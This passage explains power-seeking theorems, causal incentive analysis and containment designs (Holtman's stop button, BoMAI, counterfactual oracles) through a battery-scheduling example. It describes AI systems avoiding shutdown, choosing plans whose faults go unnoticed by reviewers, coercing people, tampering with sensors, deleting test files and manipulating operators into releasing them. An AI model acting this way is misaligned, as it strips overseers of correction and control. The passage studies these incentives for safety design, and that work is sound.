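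Turner and Tadepalli also looked at trained systems, using the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. The learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that no choice of rewards in their example can train it to leave the first room, which means it is not retargetable away from that room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, probably is. They suspect that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because people value methods that can produce many different results. This is compatible with Drexler's expectation that stronger optimization would constrain behaviour more tightly, because he had in mind a system that developers optimize for one bounded task, whereas Turner and Tadepalli were writing about methods that can train systems for many tasks.

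The battery solver is highly retargetable among schedules. If the forecast peak moves from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., it moves the sale. But no forecast will make it return a plan to lock out an engineer. DQN is similarly limited when it is stuck in the first room, but a better learning algorithm can get out of that room, whereas improving the solver's search would still only produce schedules.

Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results do not apply to procedures that cannot be retargeted. They are also less concerned about systems that can be retargeted over immediate actions but not over final outcomes, though they consider such systems less useful. The battery solver is useful because it can be directed towards any feasible result for the day, and it is limited only in that it cannot be directed towards outcomes outside its domain model.

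### What training adds

Nobody chooses an AI system's goal at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the results still hold when the goal comes from training. They assumed that a trained agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many different goals may meet this condition, and they called the set of these goals the *training-compatible goal set*.

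Their example is the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that sought the coin would have behaved the same as one that sought the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Rewards for states that the agent never visited in training don't affect whether a goal is training-compatible, so Krakovna and Kramar could permute those rewards freely and apply the retargetability theorem. They considered an agent in an unfamiliar situation where one action shuts it down. If the agent can reach and keep returning to n other states, then n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

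A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected number of discounted visits to it is more than one. In the fork, the agent first reaches a permanent state on its second step, so its discounted visits to that state add up to γ/(1 − γ). This exceeds one only when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 no state qualifies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

Survival is more attractive in this model because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once and no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, shutting down could be a way to avoid them. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, and that the new situation never leads back to any state seen in training. They list all of these assumptions except the single reward for shutdown as simplifications for later work to relax.

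The battery solver has no training-compatible goal set because an engineer wrote its score directly. A solver with a learned component might have one, in which case we could not tell from the engineer's formula what that component was optimizing.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on the results by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his points to apply to the theorems that build on those results.

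He objects that the argument relies on "premise shifting". To conclude that AI would permanently disempower humanity, the argument must show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals could be to help people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

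In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave it, and only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

If the first action in the fork leads to 81 permanent Dreamland states instead of the single shutdown state, and the hub still leads to nine states, a long-run chooser takes the first action with probability 81/90. Its chance of choosing a harmless retirement rises from 10% to 90%, although it does no more in Dreamland than it would after a shutdown.

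Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two awkward options. They can say that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them safe. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, both here and in the original argument. The second option is more plausible, and it weakens the argument. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which differences between states affect its rewards.

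Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent by counting permutations of its values. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else 2 or less. It would avoid shutdown under most permutations of those values, but it chooses shutdown under the values it actually has. Thorstad rejects the reply that the agent could easily have had different values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those two values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations in which a crime has the highest value, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

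Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that some permutations are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find. The dispute remains open for trained agents because it depends on how training selects goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set, while Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values fairly well. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a sensible answer in a conversation is weak evidence about how a system would act if it had real opportunities.

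### Tarsney's partial defence

An earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, helped prompt Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems make narrow assumptions about goals and environments, but he thinks the basic idea behind them contains some truth.

Tarsney replaces the stream of discounted rewards with a decision tree. The agent passes through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome, and only that outcome has utility. Its power at any point is the set of lotteries it can still obtain, where a lottery gives the probability of each outcome. He then asks what an agent would choose if its utilities were random, with every rearrangement of them equally likely.

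If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, which a surviving agent could roughly reproduce by doing nothing.

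Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control, here with ten possible outcomes:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- The agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

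Whether an agent gains more power by ruling out a disaster or by making one outcome more likely depends on what it wants. An agent that would accept anything except the disaster prefers to rule it out, because its chance of success is then 100% instead of 92%. If the agent wants only one particular outcome, it prefers to make that outcome more likely, because its chance of success is then 25% instead of 11%.

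The theory predicts more when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected a very good result or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney thinks his results may predict little in a world with many agents, where none can get close to absolute power. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones.

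The battery solver already has absolute power in its own domain model, because it can select any feasible schedule and the equations then determine the result with certainty. No other starting position could give it more power. The decision tree also has no branch in which someone switches the solver off, so it lacks the comparison that Tarsney's argument about survival requires.

### When a person has written the score

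Thorstad's point about permutations is strongest for a solver whose score was written by hand. Counting reward functions is a way of reasoning about an unknown goal, but the battery solver's goal is a single line that the firm can read. The firm can therefore work out what this score favours, without asking what most scores would favour.

The Dreamland objection is nearly as strong here. An engineer could record the battery's charge in steps of 1% instead of as full or empty. The model would then have many more states, but if the moves and prices stayed the same, the same schedule would still earn the most.

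Premise shifting is a weaker objection here because the claim about narrow solvers is that they have no tendency to resist correction at all. Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, but a solver that delayed its own shutdown by an hour would be a counterexample to that claim, even if it threatened nobody.

Thorstad acknowledges that simple hand-written rules, such as a hand-written score, can miss what people meant. He mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. He expects language models to avoid many such mistakes because they understand what people intend. The battery solver doesn't understand this, so if someone types an hour's price as £700 instead of £70, it will plan to sell in that hour, and the firm may lose money.

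Even a badly wrong score would only produce a bad schedule. If an engineer shuffled the 24 prices or gave every state in the domain model a random reward, as the theorems do, the solver would still return charge, hold or discharge for each hour. Permuting rewards moves them between existing states and never creates a state in which the solver has extra servers. The protection against seeking outside power therefore depends on the program searching only the engineer's model, and doesn't require a good score.

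An outside observer could still describe the same program with a larger Markov decision process whose states include the firm's computers and staff. In that description the solver is not an optimal agent. It is closer to the procedure that always picks the ghost, since no change to the forecast prices would redirect its search towards the computers or staff. The theorems give no reason to expect the solver to seek power over the computers or staff, but they also cannot rule out that a schedule affects them by accident. Whether it does depends on how the firm has connected the program to them.

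## Is it the single output or the solver's model that removes the incentive?

Unlike an agent, the battery solver returns one plan and then stops, and its model leaves out the people who might stop it. Only the second difference removes the incentive to resist correction. A program that returns a single plan can still select one that avoids shutdown, if its model includes shutdown and shutdown lowers the plan's score.

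### One choice among whole trajectories

The earlier fork was between permanent shutdown and a hub with n permanent states beyond it. We can replace the step-by-step agent with a planner that lists every complete trajectory, scores each by the reward of its final state, prints the best one and exits. With the same random rewards, the planner picks shutdown with probability 1/(n + 1), just as the agent did at γ = 1. The probabilities match because the fork is deterministic, so the agent gains nothing by deciding later.

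In a world with chance events, deciding later has some value, but a program can also capture that value in a single output by printing a whole policy as a table. A table for running the battery over ten years might include an entry for what to do when an engineer arrives to switch the system off. The firm would receive the table as one file, and software that followed it would behave exactly like the agent.

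When n = 9, deleting the shutdown state from the planner's model leaves nine trajectories, and the planner picks each with probability 1/9. It never picks shutdown, but it isn't avoiding it, because its model has no shutdown option to compare with the others. If engineers intend to cut the power during one of the nine trajectories, the planner is as likely to choose that trajectory as any other.

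Returning a single plan reduces a solver's ability to resist correction, but its incentive to resist depends on what affects its score. When a trader logs in to change the schedule, a policy can respond, for example by selling all the stored energy at once, while a fixed list of 24 moves can't.

### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers have a way to work out that dependence without running the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision and its effects. A diagram has three kinds of node:

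- a decision node for what the system chooses;
- a utility node for the number it maximizes;
- structure nodes for everything else that matters.

An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop.

In the battery solver's diagram, the decision is the schedule and the utility is the forecast profit. The forecast prices have arrows to the schedule, because the solver reads them first, and to the profit. The schedule has arrows to the stored energy and to the profit. If a schedule that breaks the storage limits counts as worthless, the stored energy also has an arrow to the profit. The diagram has no node for a trader, an engineer or a computer.

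The results in *Agent Incentives* cover diagrams with a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues count the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process as one decision. A "single-decision" system can therefore be a long-running agent, and the results cover the ten-year table as well as systems such as the battery solver.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that if we treat a policy as one decision, we can no longer say which of the agent's many actions an incentive belongs to. For the ten-year table, we might learn that there is an incentive to influence the engineers but not whether it applies in the first week or the last year.

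### The instrumental control incentive

For any variable in a diagram, we can ask whether the system would gain from controlling it and whether it can. The battery solver's score would rise if the evening price doubled, so it would gain from controlling prices. But it has no way to control them, because its schedule has no effect on the forecast.

Earlier work addressed only the first question. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why this overstates the incentives that affect what an agent does. Under the older definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

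An *instrumental control incentive* requires a yes to both questions. In slightly simplified notation, *Agent Incentives* defines it as follows. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

The symbols mean:

- E is an expected value, calculated with the system following the optimal policy;
- U is the score;
- pa is what the system knows when it decides;
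- X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d;
- U(X_d) is the score if X took that value while everything else stayed as the optimal decision made it.

Carey and colleagues specify that the inequality must hold for at least one alternative decision d, in at least one situation that could really arise.

U(X_d) is what the score would be if switching to decision d affected the world only through X. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects both how many students attend and how well they do in a test. To isolate the effect of attendance, we imagine that the lecture stays offline but as many students attend as would have if it were online. If the expected test results change, attendance is one route by which the decision affects the score. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the same idea as giving the system two copies of its decision,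 one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy can change the score, the incentive exists.

The diagram alone is often enough to settle the question. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* states that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The "only if" half is easy to prove. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to the score, changing X doesn't change the score. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

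"Admits" is weaker than "has". It means that the incentive exists for some equations that fit the arrows, though perhaps not for those of the system in question. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the equations are, but if there is a path, someone still has to calculate whether the system's own equations produce the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the criterion. It shows whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. Whoever draws the diagram must know the causal relationships, and diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The definition also leaves out side effects. Even if every optimal policy affected X in the same way, there would be no incentive if X had no influence on the score.

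### One answer that can move a market

Under the criterion, a system with one modest output can have a reason to influence the world. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider a system that only answers questions and is rewarded when its answer is correct. Someone asks it what a share's price will be in a week. People trade on the answer, and their trades move the price. This creates a causal path from the answer, through the state of the world, to the reward. If investors trust the system, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy and so earn the reward.

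The question-answering system and the battery solver both give one output per problem, but their scores are settled at different times. The battery solver finishes calculating its score before anyone sees the schedule, so nothing people do with the schedule can change the score. The question-answering system's answer is scored a week after it is given, and people can act on it in the meantime.

Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy from Stuart Armstrong called a counterfactual oracle. After each question, the operators toss a biased coin. On heads, they read the answer and set the reward to 0, even if the answer is right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later checks it and gives a reward of 1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. The answer can therefore influence the world only when it can't affect the reward. The system still has to answer well, because it has no information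 about how the coin will land. The remedy depends on the operators never looking at an answer that will be scored, and it works only for questions whose answers people can find without the system.

### A schedule that people rarely override

Suppose a trader reviews each day's battery schedule and may override it, in which case it earns nothing. The solver has two candidates. Schedule A earns £100 if it runs, but there is a 30% chance that the trader overrides it. Schedule B earns £90, with a 10% chance of an override. What the solver picks depends on how its model treats overrides:

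| How the model treats overrides | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Incentive to influence overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | £100 | £90 | A | No |
| Gives every schedule the same 20% chance | £80 | £72 | A | No |
| Gives each schedule its own chance, but credits the full profit anyway | £100 | £90 | A | No |
| Gives each schedule its own chance, and an overridden schedule earns £0 | £70 | £81 | B | Yes |

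In the last row, a path runs from the schedule, through the override, to the score. The best choice is B, with an expected score of £81. If B kept its £90 but had A's chance of an override, its expected score would fall to £63. Under the formula, this difference means the solver has an instrumental control incentive on overrides.

The other rows break the path at different points. In the first, the override isn't in the diagram. In the second, the override affects the score but the schedule doesn't affect the override, so the solver would gain from fewer overrides but can't reduce them. In the third, the schedule affects the override, but the override doesn't affect the score.

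The incentive can also exist without changing which schedule the solver picks. If A's chance of an override were 15% instead of 30%, A would score £85 and the solver would pick it over B. But with B's 10% chance, A would score £90, so the incentive is still there. A third schedule with A's profits and a lower chance of an override would beat both. Testers who only checked which schedule the solver picked would miss the incentive.

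The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose the trader rarely overrides A and often overrides B. A solver whose model leaves out overrides would still pick A, and would appear to be avoiding them. But it would also have picked A if the trader often overrode A and rarely overrode B.

The result in the last row doesn't require an agent. The solver makes one choice from a closed action set, with a 24-hour horizon, and still gives up £10 of planned profit to make an override less likely. Of the five premises in the argument for narrow solvers, only the fourth fails here, the premise that the domain model contains nothing about the people who might correct the solver.

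That premise can also cost the firm money. If the chances of an override are accurate, a solver that ignores them earns an average of £70 a day instead of £81. An engineer who notices the loss has a commercial reason to add overrides to the model, and may not think of this as a safety decision.

### Is the solver avoiding correction or avoiding mistakes?

Choosing B may be what the firm wants. If the trader overrides A because it would overheat the battery, and B wouldn't, then the solver has removed a reason for correction. But B might overheat the battery just as often, only at 3 a.m., when the trader is asleep. In that case the solver has avoided correction without fixing the fault.

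The 10% chance of an override is the same in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. To do that, we need to separate the chance that a schedule has a fault from the chance that the trader notices. In this table, a trader overrides every fault that he notices and nothing else:

| | Chance of a fault | Chance the trader notices it | Chance of an override | Score if overrides earn £0 | Score if faults earn £0 |
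|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 30% | 100% | 30% | £70 | £70 |
| Schedule B, fewer faults | 10% | 100% | 10% | £81 | £81 |
| Schedule B, hidden faults | 30% | 33% | 10% | £81 | £63 |

If the score penalizes overrides, B scores higher than A in both cases. On about one day in five, B has hidden faults, the battery overheats, and the solver counts the full £90. If the score penalizes the faults themselves, whether or not anyone notices them, B scores higher only when it has fewer faults.

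So the engineer can keep most of the benefit by modelling the reason for an override and leaving the trader out of the model. The solver then has a harmless incentive to avoid overheating the battery and no incentive to escape the trader's attention. This works only for faults the engineer has thought of. Firms employ people to review schedules partly because reviewers notice problems that nobody put in the model, and an override may be the only record of those problems.

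For any solver that scores better when people intervene less, we can check whether the plan would still win if people watched every part of it equally closely. The hidden-fault version of B would not, because its chance of an override would rise to 30% and its score would fall to £63.

These calculations treat the trader's behaviour as a fixed probability. A real trader who finds overheated batteries in the morning will start checking the night-time hours, and B will lose its advantage. Everitt and colleagues warn that the single-decision criterion is reliable only when nothing else adapts to the change under study.

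### When overrides enter through the data

An engineer can also put overrides into the model without meaning to. Suppose the firm replaces the profit equation with a function, fitted to past results, that predicts a schedule's profit. The recorded profit is £0 on days when the trader stepped in. With enough data, the function will predict about £70 for schedules like A and £81 for schedules like B, so the solver will choose B even though the program has no explicit term for overrides.

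A diagram would make the new solver look safer than it is, because it would show one arrow from the schedule to the predicted profit and no trader in between. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the same problem in actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions to get a high rating from another, the critic, which learns to predict the actual reward. The actor behaves as if it had an incentive to control the state of the world, even though it has none by the single-decision criterion. This happens because the critic's ratings already reflect what happens in the world.

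*Agent Incentives* suggests how to avoid this in its main example, a system that recommends posts to a user. If the system is scored by actual clicks, it has an incentive to change the user's opinions, because emotional users may click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring it by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. They add that this model must predict what the original user would click on, ignoring any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One way to do this is to train it on how many clicks each post would get if shown alone.

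For the battery, the equivalent is to record what each overridden schedule would have earned if it had run, which is easy because the firm knows the day's prices afterwards. The fitted function would then predict £100 for A and £90 for B, as the original equation did. Deleting the overridden days would also work for A and B, but it generally leaves fewer examples of the kinds of schedule that traders dislike.

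### Planning in a world where the stop button does nothing

The battery solver's model leaves people out because nobody needed them to schedule a battery. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies the same principle deliberately to systems with much broader abilities. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.)

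Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The *learning world* is where the agent acts and collects observations. The *planning world* is a model the agent builds at every step from what it has learned so far. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world. Holtman deliberately makes parts of the planning world inaccurate, whereas most designers try to make it as accurate as possible.

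One of his agents has an emergency stop button. In the learning world, pressing it puts the agent into a stopped mode, where it does nothing from then on. The planning world has no such mode. People there can still press the button, and the agent may correctly predict that they will, but a press doesn't change what the agent can do next. Preventing a press therefore doesn't raise a plan's score, and any resources spent on it are wasted. This corresponds to the third row in the table of battery models, where the solver's model includes each schedule's chance of an override but still credits the full profit.

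Holtman's agent chooses again at every step, may run for a very long time and can plan without a time limit, yet it has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing the button. A single output is therefore not necessary to remove the incentive, and the trajectory planner at the fork showed that it is not enough either.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice that the button stands between it and its reward. Holtman replies that this treats two agents as one. The reward function belongs to the agent in the planning world, where the button does nothing. The program in the learning world only copies out actions. One could assign it a reward function too, but the one that fits its behaviour gives a point for each action that follows the design, and an agent with that reward function would have no reason to object to the button. The reply is convincing as long as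 the program does choose its actions this way, which depends on the code and not on how intelligent the planner is.

Holtman is more worried about *indirect* incentives. He imagines an agent rewarded for making paperclips that considers threatening people until they help. Its model of people may predict that threats work better if it first blocks their access to the button. In the planning world, the button has no effect on the agent's own operation, but it does affect people's behaviour and, through that, the number of paperclips. The incentive disappears if people always reach the button first, because the plan then fails, but if the agent finds a plan with a good chance of blocking them in time, it may carry it out.

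To reduce this risk, Holtman adds two automatic stops. One halts the agent after a fixed time, in case nobody is left to press the button. The other halts it if its expected score in the planning world rises above a set limit, since a sudden jump could mean that it has found a way to gain a lot of power. In the lucky version of the paperclip story, the plan to coerce people has such a high expected score that the second stop halts the agent before it takes the first step.

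The battery solver has no indirect incentives of this kind because its model contains no people to threaten. Holtman removes one effect of the button from a model that still contains people. This is an advantage of a narrow domain, since a designer who wants a broad planner to know about people has to look for every path that runs through them, and could miss one.

Holtman names three more ways for the design to fail. The agent might damage the button for some unrelated reason, such as needing the metal in it. Errors in its learned model might make a harmful action look harmless. Or it might hit the button's wiring while taking a random action, as many learning systems do to explore. He thinks no technique can reduce these risks to zero, so he recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

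The same method can shorten an agent's horizon. Another of Holtman's agents acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, because its planning world ends there. It never builds abilities that would only help after more than N steps, and mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. But within those N steps, its planning world is as accurate as the agent can make it. If a shutdown could happen at step 2 and N is 10, the agent still has eight steps of reward to protect. A short horizon therefore only weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown, whereas the missing stop mode removes it.

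### Settling the score before the door opens

The setup for BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, prevents events outside the room from affecting the agent's reward, without deleting anything from its model. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes how the agent runs in episodes. The agent prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent chooses actions to maximize only the current episode's reward.

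The agent's text can still change the outside world once the operator leaves, and those changes can affect the agent's rewards in later episodes. However, those later rewards don't count towards its current choice.

Neither the room nor the short episodes would be enough alone. If the operator had a phone, the agent could try to persuade someone outside to interfere before the episode ended. If the agent cared about later episodes, it could use this one to gain power outside and benefit in a later one.

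The agent can still have an incentive to influence things inside the room, including the operator. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, the agent gets as much reward for a convincing answer as for a correct one. Cohen and colleagues accept this and argue that it isn't dangerous, because people can find the mistake later and try again. They suggest using another episode to ask for the best argument against the first answer. Whether a wrong answer is harmless depends on what the operator does with it after leaving, which the proof doesn't cover.

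It is harder to make the agent believe that outside power is useless, because it acts on a model it learns from experience. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* treats that model as a black box because it need not contain anything people would recognize as a description of the world, so nobody can simply read it to find out what the agent believes about the door.

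Experience alone may not correct an agent's dangerous belief about where its reward comes from. Cohen and colleagues compare one model in which the reward is what the operator types with another in which it is the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models predict every past reward perfectly. Their predictions about the future differ because, under the second model, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

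The solution is to make the agent favour models that need little memory. Each model can use at most ℓ memory cells during an episode, and its starting probability is proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. Needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting probability to about a thousandth if β is 0.5, and to a ten-billionth if β is 0.1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate the outside world as well as the room during the episode, so it should need more cells. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens can leave simulating it until the episode is over.

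From this the paper proves that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only *benign* models approaches 1. In a benign model, the current rewards don't depend on any outside event that the agent's current actions caused. The result rests on several assumptions:

- the agent's initial set of models includes a true one;
- every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one;
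- no information leaves the room while the door is closed;
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, since the agent has to consider models of the entire world. The second is the most open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for it from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, where the better-performing agents used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and call for more work on it. The theorem also applies only after some unspecified number of episodes, so it doesn't rule out an attempt to influence the outside world before then.

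BoMAI is safe only if it learns that outside power won't raise its current reward. This is true, so a better learning system helps BoMAI reach the right belief. Holtman's agent, by contrast, is safe only if it plans on the false assumption that the stop button won't stop it, and its designer has to keep that assumption in place however much the agent learns.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties in a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that an agent will behave nicely. Their diagram shows how the room works, but the agent could have a different model of the room. The battery solver's model doesn't differ from the diagram, because the program searches the same two equations that an engineer would draw as a diagram.

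## Can a plan have effects its action set does not list?

A battery schedule is a list of 24 moves, each to charge, hold or discharge, but it can have other effects. Traders at other firms may see and copy it. The software that passes it to the market may misread it. The computer that produced it also drew power, warmed the room and gave off weak radio waves. A *side channel* is an effect of a solver's output or operation that the action set does not list.

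Every program that runs on a real machine has side channels, so a closed action set never lists everything a solver can cause. The solver has an incentive to use a side channel only if doing so can raise its score, which requires a causal path from the output, through the side channel's effect, to the score.

| Route | Example for the battery | When it could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| People react to the plan | Other traders copy the schedule, which moves the price | The score depends on prices after they have seen it |
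| Another program misreads the plan | Market software enters each trade an hour late | The score depends on what that software does |
| The computation has physical effects | The processor gives off radio waves | The score comes from a measurement that radio waves can disturb |

The battery solver's score meets none of these conditions because the program calculates it from forecast prices before anyone receives the schedule, but other systems do meet them.

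### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm tests a batch of candidate designs, keeps the better ones, combines and randomly alters them, and tests again. In this experiment, it chose how to connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but the algorithm had none available.

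The algorithm tested every candidate on the real board. A computer set the switches, waited five milliseconds and measured the output. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. It also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, because working oscillators almost never arise by chance and the algorithm needed something to build on. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

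Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, and that the waves stayed stable long enough to earn the circuits a good score. The metal tracks printed on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance the circuits needed to receive the waves.

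The list of parts was fixed, but it did not limit what each part could do. A switch meant only to make or break a connection turned out to be a useful component itself. Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment around them. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and some earlier circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

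None of this was power-seeking. The circuits received signals from the PCs but did not affect the PCs, and they gained no advantage in later tests. The PCs are the better example of an outward effect, since they emitted radio waves while running unrelated programs. But nobody was scoring the PCs on their radio waves, so that effect created no incentive.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation would have been very unlikely to produce the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit and would have had no reason to include the PCs. Bird and Layzell count this limit as a drawback because they wanted machines to develop new kinds of sensor, but it is an advantage for someone who wants a solver to stay within its domain.

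The firm would lose that advantage if it tried out candidate schedules on the real battery and used the profit shown on a meter as the score. Any schedule that made the meter read too high would then score higher than it should. Holtman discusses the same problem for an agent rewarded according to a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent could raise its reward by making more paperclips, but also by altering the sensor or the computer memory that receives the readings.

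Holtman suggests capping the reward, so that absurdly high readings earn nothing extra, and fitting alarms around the sensor and the computer. In his example, the agent estimates that it has a 99% chance of tampering without setting off an alarm. If the penalty for an alarm is 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering, the expected penalty is twice that gain (1% of 200), so tampering isn't worthwhile. This relies on the agent predicting the alarms accurately. The firm can avoid the problem by calculating the score from forecast prices, as it already does.

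### Errors in a simulator

A solver that is scored in a simulator can still exploit the simulator's mistakes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. Several involve faulty simulators:

- In 1997 an engineer tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.
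- A team searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, and the next result broke a different physical law.
- Simulated creatures learned to swim at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because fast movements caused errors in the simulator's calculations that gave them free energy.

These designs scored well because of effects that existed only in the simulator. Outside it they would fail. A carrier that used the evolved brakes could lose an aircraft, but the error would not give the design any influence over the engineers or their computers.

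A similar mistake could affect the battery. Suppose an engineer adds energy losses to the domain model and types 110% where she meant 90%, so that the modelled battery returns more energy than it stores. Even if the price is £50 all day, the solver will return a plan that charges and discharges the battery in alternate hours. The model predicts a profit of £5 per cycle, or £60 over 12 cycles. The real battery returns only 90% of the energy, so the firm loses £60 instead. A better solver would not prevent this and could make it worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that exploits an error.

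Even a simulated test can have outside effects if the candidates are programs. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving new versions of it. Each version's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One version deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that version and all the others.

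The deletion was a real effect on the computer, and it raised the score. GenProg could cause it because it had to run each candidate to score it. The battery solver only has to multiply and add to score a schedule, since a schedule is a list of numbers and contains no instructions for the computer to carry out.

### When another program reads the output

In one story from the same collection, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format let it choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move. The opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

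The game's rules did not cover an opponent's memory. The distant move's effect on that memory raised the network's score because the network was playing against real programs. Against a simulated opponent with no memory limit, the move would have wasted a turn.

The battery schedule's format leaves less room for this kind of surprise. It has 24 entries with three permitted values each, and the receiving software can reject anything else. But if the solver numbers the hours from one and the market software from zero, every trade will happen at the wrong time. The firm may lose money, but the solver calculates its score before this happens, so its search does not favour schedules that the other program will misread.

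### Systems that answer questions

People are harder to account for than software because their reactions depend on what an output means to them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue that most *oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions, would have a reason to manipulate their users even if their confinement were otherwise perfect.

The model has one step, in which the oracle receives a question and picks an answer from a set. Most answers end the episode in the ordinary way. At least one would eventually lead people to release the oracle, perhaps through persuasion or bribery, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes its reward will therefore give such an answer, whether or not it is true.

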